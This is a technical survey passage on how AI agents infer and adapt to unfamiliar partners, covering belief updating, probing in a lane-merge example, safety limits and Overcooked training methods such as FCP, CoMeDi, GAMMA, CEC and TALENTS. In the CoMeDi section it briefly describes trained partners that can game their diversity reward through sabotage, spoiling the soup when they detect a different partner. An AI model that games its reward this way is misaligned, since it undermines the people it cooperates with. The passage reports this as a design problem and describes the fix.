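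The program worked well in a simulated household with 20 capabilities, where its error was close to zero after five tasks. It had more trouble in a simulated cooking game. It learned roughly what its partner could do and assigned the partner fewer impossible actions, but for two of the three kinds of partner it still proposed moves that clashed with the partner's plan about as often as before. There are many equally good ways to make a salad, so a partner's ability to chop was not enough to predict whether it would.

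Tisnikar and colleagues then recorded 15 people playing 15 rounds each. The original program rarely found a plan that resembled a person's play, and its errors were 0.49, 0.75 and 0.46 for the three sets of restrictions. An improved version compared each person's play with up to 50 different plans and accepted a list if any plan matched, which cut the errors to 0.29, 0.39 and 0.27.

That is a large improvement on a poor starting point. If the error is the share of the ten capabilities that the program got wrong, assuming that everyone could do everything would give an error of 0.30 for the players who could not handle the three vegetables, compared with 0.29 for the improved version. Each player could overrule the assistant's next move, so the recordings reflect the player's own plan more closely than a recording of traffic would.

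### Learned codes and type confounding

Another approach uses a neural network to learn how to describe types. The network takes in recordings of many training partners and compresses each partner's recent behaviour into a short string of numbers, called a code. A second network tries to predict or reconstruct the partner's behaviour from that code. Partners who behave similarly get similar codes, and the AI's policy takes the code as an extra input. Designers don't have to list the types or guess what drivers want. But people can't interpret the numbers, and the network also assigns codes to kinds of partner that were absent from training, with nothing to show that those codes are guesses.

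In *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification*, Xing, Gu and colleagues (2023) identify a problem that affects both learned codes and handwritten lists. A type groups individuals who differ in other ways, and the AI usually learns one best response for the whole group. In type confounding, the response that looks best for the group is worse for every kind of individual in it. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. Xing and colleagues illustrate it with medical records, treating a patient with kidney stones as the partner and the choice of operation as the policy.

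| Patients who recovered | Open surgery | Closed surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better for both small and large stones, but closed surgery did better overall because doctors had used open surgery mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat. A standard learning program trained on the totals chose closed surgery. A tutoring program could make the same mistake and treat full explanations as harmful if its records came from a time when only the weakest students received them.

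Xing and colleagues correct for this by reweighting each result. The weight is how often the AI used a policy across the whole type, divided by how often it used that policy on this kind of individual. Half of all patients had open surgery, but only 24% of those with small stones did (87 patients), so each of those 87 results counts about twice. Each open-surgery result for a large stone counts as about two thirds of a result. With these weights, the success rate is 83% for open surgery and 78% for closed surgery, which reverses the ranking.

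The correction works only if the records show which kind of individual each result came from, and if no other hidden difference biases the results. If the hospital had not recorded the size of the stones, nobody could have computed the weights.

Collecting more of the same data doesn't solve the problem, because the bias comes from who received which treatment. Xing and colleagues also tested for this bias in a hunting game where one policy was best with every teammate. Four existing methods with learned codes chose other policies when the training pairings favoured those policies. Watching a teammate for 15 steps instead of 5 raised their share of correct choices by only about 10%, still about 40% short of the corrected method. The experiment changed how long the methods observed each teammate, not how much training data they had, so the claim that more data wouldn't help rests on the argument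 about bias.

### Choosing an action under uncertainty

No matter how the AI represents types, it has to act on its belief about its partner. The easiest rule is to play the best response to the most likely type. Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues (*Making Friends in the Dark*, 2023) describe PLASTIC, an earlier framework for ad hoc teamwork, as working this way. Ghosh and colleagues' loop and Tisnikar and colleagues' program also act on a single best estimate. The rule is dangerous in the merge. After the other car eases off once, Y is the most likely type, with probability 0.78, so the AI's car goes and loses 12.2 points on average.

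Ribeiro and colleagues' own agent uses its whole belief. It stores a policy for each possible combination of task and teammate, averages the policies' action probabilities, weighted by its belief in each combination, and picks its action at random from the resulting probabilities. With a belief of 0.78 in Y, a car using this rule would go 78% of the time. The 0.9 threshold comes from a different rule, in which the AI averages each action's payoff over its belief and takes the action with the highest average.

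The table shows each rule's payoff in the merge if the car has time for one observation and half of all drivers are Y. The last row is for a car that edges towards the lane before it decides.

| Rule | If the driver eases off | If he does not | Average reward per merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the likeliest type | Go | Wait | -5.5 |
| Mix the best responses by belief | Go 78% of the time | Go 27% of the time | -13.7 |
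| Highest average payoff | Wait | Wait | 0 |
| Edge first, then highest average payoff | Go | Wait | 1.25 |

Mixing does badly here because one wrong move can do so much harm. It did much better in Ribeiro and colleagues' tests, where a wrong step usually wasted only a little time. Their agent saw neither its teammate's actions nor the full state of the game. In a navigation task it scored 86.5, against 93.4 for an agent that knew the right model and 39.9 for one that picked among the stored policies at random. In their version of the cooking game it did no better than picking at random, though scores varied so widely that the comparison means little. Across the games, the agent's average belief in the correct model reached about 70% after ten steps and 90% after twenty. Those beliefs are useful when mistakes do little harm, but after ten steps a merging car would still be too uncertain to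 act.

### What a probe is worth

A probe is an action taken partly to learn the partner's type from its reaction. The merging car can probe by edging towards the line while staying in its lane. Suppose this loses the car 1 point through lower speed and discomfort but draws a clearer reaction, so that a Y driver now eases off with probability 0.9 and an N driver with probability 0.05.

If the driver eases off, the probability that he is type Y rises from 0.5 to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.025), or about 0.95, and the car should go. If he doesn't, it falls to about 0.10 and the car should wait. In 45% of all merges, the car moves in front of a Y driver and gains 10 points. In 2.5%, it moves in front of an N driver and loses 90. The average is 4.5 - 2.25 = 2.25 points, or 1.25 after subtracting 1 point for the probe.

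Passive watching for the same length of time carries no penalty, but it also has no value, because information is valuable only if it can change what the AI does. Seeing the other driver ease off once raises the car's belief only to 0.78, so the car waits whatever it sees.

The probe is better than waiting, watching once or going immediately when the car's initial belief in Y is between about 0.41 and 0.98. Below that range, the driver is too unlikely to make room for the probe to be worthwhile, and above it, the car does better to go immediately. At a belief of 0.5, this probe would stop being worthwhile if the penalty for making it exceeded 2.25, and no probe could be worth more than 5, the value of knowing the type for certain.

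An AI that averages payoffs would never edge forward just to learn its partner's type. In the simplest form of averaging, it compares immediate payoffs, and edging earns -1 while watching earns 0. In a more far-sighted form, it evaluates each action as if it would play the best response to the partner's true type from the next moment on. Watching then leads to 10 points with Y and 0 with N, an average of 5. Edging leads to 9 with Y and -1 with N, an average of 4, so the car watches.

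The far-sighted version wrongly assumes that the car will know the driver's type a moment later whether it probes or not, so probing seems to have only drawbacks. An averaging AI may still take an informative action, but only when that action is worthwhile for some other reason.

### Planning for what the AI will learn

To give a probe its proper value, the AI has to take into account that different actions lead to different beliefs. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process. It adds two things to the ordinary Markov decision process: a set of observations, and the probability of each observation given the true state and the AI's last action. The partner's type can be part of the hidden state. The AI then plans over beliefs, and the value of holding belief b is

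V(b) = max over actions a of [ r(b, a) + γ · Σ P(z | b, a) · V(b′) ]

where r(b, a) is the average immediate reward, z runs over the possible observations, and b′ is the belief that Bayes' rule produces after action a and observation z. Edging forward earns its value through the last term, because it leads to beliefs of 0.95 and 0.10, where the car knows what to do, and watching leads to 0.78 and 0.27, where it waits either way. Albrecht and colleagues' planner works on the same principle, and they note that it needs no separate instruction to explore. But its estimate of what a probe will reveal is only as good as its list of types.

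Looking further ahead can change the plan. If the car has time for two observations, watching twice is worth 0.65, and watching first and edging only if the driver eases off is worth 2.25. The best plan, worth 2.46, is to edge, and to edge again if he eases off. To find this plan, the car has to consider both ways of observing, both reactions to each, and all of its options after each reaction.

With ten actions and ten possible reactions at each step, a planner looking five steps ahead has 10 billion sequences to consider. The planning time in Albrecht and colleagues' method grows exponentially with the number of steps, and in practice they limit it to a fixed number. In their 78 games, planning far enough ahead reduced the harm from a poor prior, but planning only somewhat further ahead could increase it.

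Even approximate planning can take a long time. Ribeiro and colleagues computed an approximate solution for each of their 70 models in advance, which took 43 seconds on average for a game with about 100 states and nearly 12 hours for one with 4,831. They kept the total time manageable by solving each model separately, with the teammate's behaviour fixed, so that the work grows in proportion to the number of models. But this also means that their agent does not choose actions to find out which model is right. A car could also use solutions computed in advance, but they would cover only the situations and types of driver that the engineers had included.

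### Limits on probing

The probe above earns 1.25 points per merge, but in one merge out of forty the car moves in front of an N driver who happened to ease off. That is too often for an engineer who requires fewer than one failure in a hundred merges. Edging twice would reduce the rate to one in 800, if there is time and if the driver's second reaction is independent of his first.

The probe can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. The calculation that probing loses only 1 point assumes that edging never startles anyone. If edging made someone brake hard in more than about 1.4% of merges, losing 90 points each time, the whole gain would disappear. The estimate of that risk comes from the same list of driver types, which may not include the driver with the phone.

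For these reasons, it makes sense to set safety limits separately from the reward, so that no amount of useful information can justify an exception. In the merge, one limit might keep the car inside its own lane until its belief passes a threshold higher than 0.9. Another might let it edge only when the driver behind has room to brake gently.

*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to check whole policies against such limits before deployment. Engineers supply recorded interactions, a set of candidate policies, the possible types of teammate, and a list of unwanted outcomes such as collisions, with the confidence they require for each. The program uses part of the recordings to estimate how the teammates behave and the rest to test the candidates. It returns the best of the candidates that it can show meet all the limits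 with the required confidence, or "No Solution" if there are none.

That last answer is valuable in a system that would otherwise always recommend something. But the method judges a new policy by reweighting what happened when earlier policies took the same actions, so recordings of cars that never edged forward contain no direct evidence about edging. Someone has to test this probe first, in simulation or on a closed track. The method also assumes that teammates respond to a situation as they did when the recordings were made. Drivers who learn that a certain make of car edges forward and then backs down may stop slowing down for it.

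## Training an AI for partners it has never met

An AI that reasons from a list of partner types is limited by the quality of that list. The alternative is to train it with many simulated partners until it can cooperate with ones it has never met. Its success then depends largely on which partners it trained with, and most of the evidence on how to choose them comes from one cooking game.

### Overcooked and the conventions of self-play

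Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, turned the video game Overcooked into a test of cooperation between people and AI. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They carry onions to a pot, which starts cooking once it holds three. The soup is ready 20 steps later, and one of them has to fetch a dish, fill it and take it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns the pair a shared reward, usually 20 points. Cooks who try to step into the same square block each other.

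Most studies use the same five kitchens. In Coordination Ring, the cooks circle a central counter and have to agree on a direction. Counter Circuit also lets them pass onions across the counter. In Forced Coordination, a barrier separates the cooks, so they have to hand things over.

Self-play settles such choices arbitrarily. Suppose two copies of a program earn 1 point if they walk round the counter in the same direction and nothing if they collide. If each copy goes clockwise 51% of the time, going clockwise earns 0.51 points on average and going anticlockwise earns 0.49. Training therefore makes clockwise more common, which raises its average score further, until the program always walks clockwise. The program would have learned to walk anticlockwise if its random starting behaviour had slightly favoured that direction.

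Once both copies of the program walk the same way around the kitchen, neither gains anything by trying the other direction, so the program never learns what to do about a cook coming towards it. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, contrast this with competitive games, where each copy is rewarded for exploiting its opponent's weaknesses and so keeps creating new situations. Lauffer and colleagues found a circular kitchen in which one policy with the right reactions is best for every partner. Self-play can easily miss that policy, because a copy that always walks clockwise never gives its partner a reason to learn those reactions.

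Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained through self-play did very well when paired with themselves. When paired with a program that imitated human players, they did significantly worse than agents trained to work with that program. A study with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

### A pool of partners

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) proposed fictitious co-play (FCP), which much later work builds on. They trained 32 partners separately by self-play, each from a different random start, so that they would pick up different conventions. They kept three versions of each partner: one untrained, one from the point where it earned half its final score, and one fully trained. Then they froze all 96 versions and trained a new agent to do as well as possible with them. The agent had to adapt to these partners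 because they no longer learned.

Training with the weaker versions was essential. When paired with a program that imitated human play, the FCP agent and its partner made 10.6 deliveries a game, compared with 4.7 for an agent trained only with fully trained partners. With an untrained partner, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Also varying the partners' network design did not improve the results.

Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each. Teams with the FCP agent scored significantly higher than teams with any of the three other kinds of agent, and people preferred the FCP agent as a partner. One of the other kinds had trained with an imitation of human play, but that imitation was based on only five recorded games per kitchen, half of which the researchers set aside for testing.

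These results show that the agent is robust, meaning it does well with many partners, but they do not establish that it adapts to its current partner. In kitchens with two pots, it used its favourite pot only about 55% of the time, much as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one. An agent without fixed habits can work well with many partners without learning anything about them.

In the merge, a car that always waits is robust because it earns 0 both with drivers who make room (Y) and with drivers who don't (N), but it doesn't adapt to them. A car adapts if it edges forward and then chooses its next move based on the driver's reaction.

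Training with a pool of simulated partners searches for the policy with the highest average reward over the pool, so the mix of partners acts as the AI's prior. If half the simulated drivers make room, training produces a car that edges, or one that waits if the simulator doesn't allow edging. If 99 out of 100 make room, training produces a car that goes at once, which loses an average of 40 points per merge on a road where only half the drivers make room.

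### Making the partners differ

Separate training runs can produce partners with much the same habits, so researchers looked for ways to make them differ. Maximum Entropy Population training (MEP) gives the partners a bonus when their actions, taken together, are hard to predict. But partners can differ in their small movements and still follow the same plan.

CoMeDi (Cross-play Optimized, Mixed-play Enforced Diversity) instead rewards partners for scoring badly with one another, so that they learn incompatible conventions. A partner can earn this reward through sabotage, by cooperating with a copy of itself but spoiling the soup when it detects a different partner. To discourage this, CoMeDi also has partners take over games that a mismatched pair started, and rewards them for playing well from there.

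Partners can also differ in what they want. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) describe a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice, but a person who dislikes onions may make tomato soup. An FCP agent ruined the person's soup because all its training partners had learned to maximise the official score and therefore cooked onions. To fix this, the researchers trained partners that had their own hidden preferences.

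### Partners from a generative model

A pool contains a limited number of partners, however carefully researchers choose it. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a pool to train a model that generates new partners. Their method, GAMMA, starts from recorded games between simulated partners, between people, or both. The model learns from these recordings to represent a player's behaviour as a code and to predict the player's next action from that code. A randomly drawn code then produces a new partner, often a blend of those in the recordings. The agent trains with a new partner in every game.

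They tested nine agents with 80 people in two kitchens. One was Counter Circuit, and the other was a harder version of it in which players can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish.

| Partners in training | Score with people, Counter Circuit | Score with people, two-soup kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| FCP pool | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Model of the FCP pool | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi pool | 56.9 | 27.1 |
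| Model of the CoMeDi pool | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| MEP pool | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Model of the MEP pool | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| One imitation of human play | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Model of human play | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Model of the MEP pool, adjusted with human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

Replacing a simulated pool with a model of it raised the score every time, though the gain for MEP in Counter Circuit was not significant. The model can't make up for a whole strategy missing from the recordings. No CoMeDi partner had learned to use tomatoes, so the model of that pool produced no partners that used them, and its agent scored poorly in the two-soup kitchen.

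The adjusted model scored highest in both kitchens. It beat the best older method by 20% in Counter Circuit and by 9% in the two-soup kitchen, well below the 60% and 43% claimed in the paper's text. The 9% difference was not significant, and the best older method in that kitchen was the agent trained with a single imitation of human play. So in the kitchen with more strategies to cover, using a modest set of human games worked about as well as the most elaborate simulation.

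Players often described the GAMMA agents as adaptive, but the scores show only that they were robust. Liang and colleagues also tried explicit adaptation by giving the agent the code representing its partner. This version learned faster at first but then got worse, because it relied too heavily on the codes from training.

### A reward for identifying the partner

In the methods described so far, the agent learns about its partner only if doing so happens to raise its score. *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called PACE, which adds a reward for finding out who the partner is and so encourages the agent to probe its partner.

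A reward for identifying the partner's type can help when the benefit of a probe comes so late in the game that ordinary training would miss it. It can also lead the AI to gather useless information. A merging car that is 99% sure the other driver will make room does better to merge at once, but with an identification bonus of more than 1 point it would edge forward first to test the driver. The bonus therefore has to shrink during training or stay small relative to the rewards for the task itself.

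### Many kitchens instead of many partners

Jha and colleagues varied the kitchen instead of the partner. In their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), an agent plays with copies of itself, and a program moves the pots, onions, dishes and serving counters to new places for each game. The program can generate about 10^17 solvable kitchens. Because the layout keeps changing, the agent can't rely on a habit such as "walk to the third square and turn left" and has to learn something more general.

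The first test used a small grid where two agents must reach different goal squares. Self-play agents learned conventions such as "red goes up, blue goes down" and failed with new partners. FCP agents learned to take whichever square the other agent left free, but they failed when the squares moved. The CEC agent scored 0.931 with new partners on a layout absent from its training, close to the 0.955 of a player who always responds perfectly.

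In Overcooked, Jha and colleagues trained agents with each method for 3 billion steps. CEC agents from separate runs cooperated better in the five standard kitchens than the other methods' agents, even though only the other methods had trained in those kitchens. In 100 newly generated kitchens, FCP scored zero, as did E3T, which trains an agent with a partly random copy of itself and has it predict its partner's actions.

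High cross-play scores can be misleading if every training run happens to pick the same convention. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired agents trained with different methods, and CEC still performed best.

The results with people were more mixed. Eighty people played in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, two kitchens that were new to CEC. CEC scored significantly higher than FCP but lower than E3T, which had trained in those kitchens. People still rated CEC a better partner than E3T, and they rated a version of CEC with some extra training in each kitchen significantly higher than E3T. CEC also bumped into people least often.

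Jha and colleagues suggest that the agent learned a general norm of keeping out of the way. Such a norm would make an agent robust because it helps nearly any partner and requires no knowledge of who the partner is.

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, a 2025 paper that used 6,000 generated kitchens, reports that selecting kitchens by the agents' score worked better than selecting them by regret. The test partner was a program adjusted to play like a person.

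### Cross-Environment Co-Play

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varies both partners and environments during training. Its method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), has two stages. In the first, the researchers train eight agents separately by self-play, each across a stream of generated kitchens. Early, middle and late versions of six agents form the partner pool, and the other two agents are kept for testing. In the second stage, the researchers freeze the pool and train the final agent, drawing a kitchen and a partner for each game.

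The final agent also has to predict what the game will look like one step later. Its memory turns everything it has seen into a code z, and a second part of the network uses z and the agent's own action a to predict the next state s′. The prediction loss is

L = average of -log p(s′ | z, a)

and training maximises J - λL, where J is the average reward over kitchens and partners and λ sets the weight of prediction. The next state depends on what the partner does, so the agent can predict well only if z contains information about the partner.

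The merge illustrates this. Y drivers ease off with probability 0.7 and N drivers with probability 0.2. If half of drivers are Y, a network that can't tell them apart does best by predicting 0.45 every time, which gives an average loss of 0.69. A network that knows the type has an average loss of 0.56. This difference gives the network an incentive to work out the type even before doing so increases its reward.

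Zhang and colleagues first tested CECP on a foraging task in which two agents must meet at one of two goals and stay there. All the methods did well with familiar partners and familiar goal locations. Self-play and FCP failed when the goals were in new locations. CEC handled new locations but did worse with new partners, and when both were new it scored about half as much as CECP.

In the five standard Overcooked kitchens, CECP agents did significantly better than the existing methods with partners from separate training runs, even though CECP had not trained in those kitchens. In 100 other new kitchens, the methods that had trained in a single kitchen failed, and CECP scored higher than CEC.

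They then recruited 73 people and assigned each to Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Everyone played one game with each of six agents, in random order: FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, PACE, CEC and CECP. CECP scored significantly higher than all the others. People also rated it more adaptive and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less. The two kitchens were new to CECP and CEC but not to the other four, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the older single-kitchen methods.

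The claim that CECP is the best available partner for people is less well supported. The study left out E3T, which had outscored CEC with people in the same two kitchens, and GAMMA, which had outscored FCP, MEP and CoMeDi with people in one of them. People also never played in the 100 generated kitchens, so the evidence from those kitchens comes only from AI partners.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for adaptation directly, by comparing each agent's actions at moments when the kitchen was in exactly the same state but the partner was an early, middle or late version. The actions depended on the partner's version significantly more than chance would explain, for every agent in every standard kitchen.

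In one such moment, the agent holds an onion, the upper pot has two onions and the nearer pot has one. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to drop its onion in the nearer pot and leave the partner to add the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to walk to the upper pot and complete that soup itself. The kitchen looks the same in both cases, so the agent must be adapting to what the partner did earlier.

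The test does not measure how many points these adjustments earn. It concerns the partner's general skill, and Zhang and colleagues note that the code captures little of what a particular partner is about to do. In the one CECP agent they examined this way, a simple classifier could predict the partner's skill level from the agent's memory, with growing accuracy as the game went on, but it could not do so from a CEC agent's memory. People had rated CEC highly for adaptability in the earlier study, so a partner's high rating is weak evidence that an agent has learned anything about that partner.

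### Whether partners or environments matter more

Jha and colleagues conclude that varying environments can be more effective than varying partners. Their most striking evidence is the scores of zero in the 100 new kitchens, but FCP and E3T had never practised handling new kitchens, so those scores show that an agent can memorise a kitchen. The results in the standard kitchens support the conclusion better, because CEC was at a disadvantage there.

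A comparison of the partner pools also supports using varied environments. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the partners in each pool act in the same situation, on a scale where 0 means identically. CECP's pool averaged 0.30, MEP's 0.34 and CoMeDi's 0.43. CECP still produced the better agent, so more varied behaviour in the pool is not enough to make an agent better. However, the two most similar partners in CECP's pool differed more than the two most similar in the other pools, which may matter more than the average.

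However, training in varied environments does not reliably prevent conventions. When Zhang and colleagues placed their self-play partners in the same spot in Coordination Ring, some preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise, although all had trained across many kitchens. The foraging result is further evidence of this.

Jha and colleagues also tested a version of their grid game with a second pair of goals, which doubled the number of ways to succeed from two to four. CEC's score with new partners fell from 0.931 to 0.404, though it still beat the population method, which scored 0.251. Varied environments seem to protect less against conventions when a task allows more of them.

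Varied environments seem to stop the agent from memorising places, while varied partners seem to stop it from relying on one set of habits. A self-driving car that has to merge needs both in training, since it will meet unfamiliar drivers on unfamiliar slip roads.

Combining them is difficult. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's random partner to CEC, the score in the standard kitchens dropped from 130.5 to 28.2. They attribute the drop to noisier training that needs larger networks and more time. CECP succeeded with a pool of trained partners and the prediction loss, and removing the loss clearly lowered its cross-play scores. But no agent in the comparison had the loss and varied kitchens without the pool, so it is unclear how much the pool contributed in Overcooked. Independent replication would also help, because GAMMA, CEC and CECP all come from overlapping groups of authors.

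### Separate routines for separate partners

In *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) keep a varied pool of partners and change how the agent makes decisions. A manager network chooses one of five or six routines, such as circling the counter in a certain direction, based on what is happening in the game. A second network carries out the routine until the manager switches to another. In earlier systems of this kind, the routines tended to become identical, so the manager's choice made no difference.

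To keep the routines apart, Ahmad and colleagues reward the second network for the difference between what it does under the current routine and what it does on average:

r = KL( π(· | s, z) ‖ π(· | s) )

Here z is the routine, s is the state of the game, and KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If two equally common routines both go clockwise, the reward is 0. If one always goes clockwise and the other always anticlockwise, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. The reward produces distinct routines, but the formula doesn't include the partner's type, so the manager has to learn from the score which routine suits which partner.

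The human study compared the method with one other system, the earlier two-level HiPT. Thirty people signed up, and 24 completed a session with each agent.

| Kitchen | Mean reward with HiPT | Mean reward with the new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 80 | 118 | 48% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136 | 198 | 46% |
| Coordination Ring | 46 | 60 | 30% |
| Counter Circuit | 40 | 63 | 58% |
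| Forced Coordination | 20 | 35 | 75% |

The new method did better in every kitchen, but the paper gives no significance test or measure of spread for these averages, and the gains of 22% to 47% stated in its text don't match them. FCP was a stronger rival than HiPT, beating it in all five kitchens in the paper's tests with a program imitating people, but people never played with FCP.

The scores again show robustness. As evidence of adaptation, Ahmad and colleagues offer recorded sessions in two kitchens, in which the agent's routines changed with the person's pattern of play. These sessions suggest adaptation, but unlike Zhang and colleagues, they did not check whether the result could be due to chance. Both studies also trained their agents with partners who keep one policy for the whole game, so they provide little evidence about partners who are swapped or change their approach halfway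 through.

### Self-play on the road

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used self-play to train a policy over 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, without any recordings of human drivers. Copies of one network drove the vehicles, with settings that varied between vehicles to produce different driving styles. These settings gave the policy some of the variety that a pool of different partners would provide. The policy outperformed earlier systems on three driving benchmarks, including scenarios recorded in real traffic.

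Self-play probably works better on the road than in the kitchen, because lane markings, signals and rights of way settle many choices that would otherwise need a convention. The result shows that a car can learn to handle much ordinary traffic without copying people.

A simulated test is weaker evidence about merging, which depends on how the driver behind reacts. If the other cars replay recorded paths, that driver cannot slow down for the merging car or close the gap. If software controls them, its rules determine when they make room. The network also cannot learn from self-play what a flash of headlights means in a particular town.

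The benchmark scores therefore show that the car is robust to the traffic in the tests. To show that it also adapts, researchers would have to put it in the same position with drivers who had behaved differently a moment earlier, and check that it treats them differently.

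## When the partner changes or adapts in return

The merge calculations so far assume that the driver's type stays the same while the car observes him, and most training partners in Overcooked keep one policy for a whole game. Real partners change, and the right response depends on why they change.

A partner may be replaced, or may start behaving differently, for reasons unrelated to the AI. For example, the driver in the next lane may turn off and be replaced by another, or may remember an appointment and stop letting people in. The AI then has to detect the change and discard its earlier estimate of the partner.

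A partner may also learn from experience. People drive differently once they are used to a car with an autopilot, and students learn from their tutors. This change is usually gradual, so the AI can track it.

The hardest case is a partner who adjusts to the AI, like drivers who stop slowing down for a make of car that always yields. The AI is then trying to predict behaviour that its own policy helps cause.

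### Why a confident belief is slow to change

Suppose the merging car travels beside the same driver in slow traffic and he eases off five times in a row. Each time multiplies the odds that he is type Y, the type that makes room, by 3.5, so the odds reach 525 to 1, a belief of 0.998. Then he changes to type N. Each time he holds his speed, the odds fall to 0.375 of their previous value, so he has to hold it five times in a row before the belief drops below the 0.9 the car needs. If he had eased off ten times before changing, he would have to hold his speed eleven times.

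The car can avoid this by allowing for change. If h is the probability that the driver's type has switched since the last observation, the car first adjusts its belief b in Y to

b′ = (1 - h) · b + h · (1 - b)

and then applies Bayes' rule as before. The adjustment is a form of forgetting, because it pulls the belief back towards 0.5 each time. The table shows its effect on a driver who has eased off five times.

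| Assumed chance of a switch (h) | Belief in Y | Holds in a row before belief falls below 0.9 | Chance that a driver who is still Y holds that many times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 | 5 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.994 | 2 | 9% |
| 5% | 0.978 | 1 | 30% |

The last column shows the rate of false alarms. Some false alarms are acceptable in the merge, because the car gives up a gap worth 10 points with each one and can lose 90 by missing a change. But if h were 25%, the belief would never reach 0.9, however often the driver eased off, and the car would never merge.

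Change detection leaves the belief alone until recent behaviour looks improbable, and then resets it. A car that resets its belief to 0.5 after three holds in a row would detect a driver's switch from Y to N within three observations about half the time. It would wrongly reset its belief about a driver who is still Y in 2.7% of runs of three observations.

### TALENTS and the partner swapped halfway

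*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) applies forgetting to a modified Overcooked with two recipes and time limits on orders. The method, TALENTS, learns codes for the behaviour of simulated partners, much as GAMMA does, and then groups the codes into clusters that serve as partner types. The agent trains with partners generated from each cluster and is given its partner's cluster.

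With a new partner the agent has to work out the cluster for itself. It uses a version of fixed share, an algorithm from 1998, which gives each of K clusters a weight that starts at 1/K. At every step:

1. The agent plays the policy for the cluster with the largest weight.
2. It sees what the partner did, multiplies each cluster's weight by p^η, where p is the probability that cluster gave to the partner's action, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.
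3. It moves every weight towards an equal share, replacing w with (1 - α) · w + α/K.

With η = 1, the second step would be Bayes' rule. TALENTS sets η to 0.2, so each observation counts for much less, and α to 0.4, so it forgets very quickly. At that rate of forgetting, no weight could exceed 0.64 in one kitchen, where the method found 11 clusters. In the merge, which has two types, the weight on Y could not exceed 0.8, so a car that needs 0.9 before acting would wait forever. TALENTS avoids this because it acts on whichever cluster has the highest weight, which is reasonable in a kitchen, where a wrong guess usually wastes a few seconds.

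To test forgetting, the researchers replaced the partner at step 1,200 of a 2,400-step game with one that had different preferences. A version of TALENTS without forgetting failed to update its belief to the new partner and earned less in the second half than TALENTS did. This is direct evidence that forgetting helps when a partner is replaced, though the new partner did not adapt to the agent.

With 12 unseen simulated partners that stayed the same, TALENTS had the highest average score in three of four kitchens. In the fourth, Forced Coordination, it did worse than an agent trained directly with the partner pool. In a separate test of the number of clusters, the agent scored 866 with 11 clusters and 651 with one, where it had no partner type to infer. It scored 620 with four, so adding clusters did not always help.

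In the human study, 119 participants each played three four-minute games in one kitchen, with TALENTS, GAMMA and the agent trained directly with the pool. TALENTS scored significantly higher than the other two. The reported statistics imply that about 86 people remained in the score comparison after the researchers removed inactive players. Nobody played with the version of TALENTS that doesn't forget, so the study doesn't show whether forgetting helped when the partner was a person.

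Fixed share also guarantees that, over T steps in which the best cluster changes m - 1 times, its total prediction loss exceeds that of the best sequence of clusters by at most the order of √(T(m ln K + m ln(T/m))). This assumes that α suits the number of changes. For one swap in 2,400 steps, α would be near 0.0004. The paper concludes that with a truly new partner the agent does no worse than the best response to the nearest familiar strategy. That is too strong, because the guarantee limits errors in predicting the partner but not lost reward.

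### Training with partners who adapt

Forgetting helps an AI keep up with a partner, but not predict how the partner will react to the AI's behavior. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) trained agents to work with partners that react to them. In their version of Overcooked, two cooks have 40 steps to deliver one of three salads, and each salad needs an ingredient from each cook's side. They play five such episodes in a row and cannot talk. If both wait for the other to choose, they make nothing, and if each insists on a different salad, they end up with two unfinished ones.

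The training has three levels. Level 0 consists of handwritten programs that each always make the same salad, whatever the other cook does. Level 1 agents train with these programs and learn to wait and follow, choosing their salad after their partner in 85.5% of episodes. The final, Level 2 agent then trains with ten Level 1 agents that no longer learn. Because its partners wait, it learns to lead, and it chose first in 79.6% of episodes with new Level 1 partners.

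Freezing the lower levels prevents the partners from developing a private convention during training. Agents that learned together succeeded in every episode with their training partners, but in only 18.75% of episodes with partners from other runs.

The Level 2 agent succeeded in 82% of episodes with ten Level 1 partners it had not trained with, compared with 63% for the same network trained only with Level 0 programs. Five other designs also did better after nested training. PACE rose from 56% to 83% and LIAMx from 35% to 92%, so the choice of training partners seems to matter more than the design of the network. However, the test partners came from the same procedure as the training partners, so they too tended to wait and follow.

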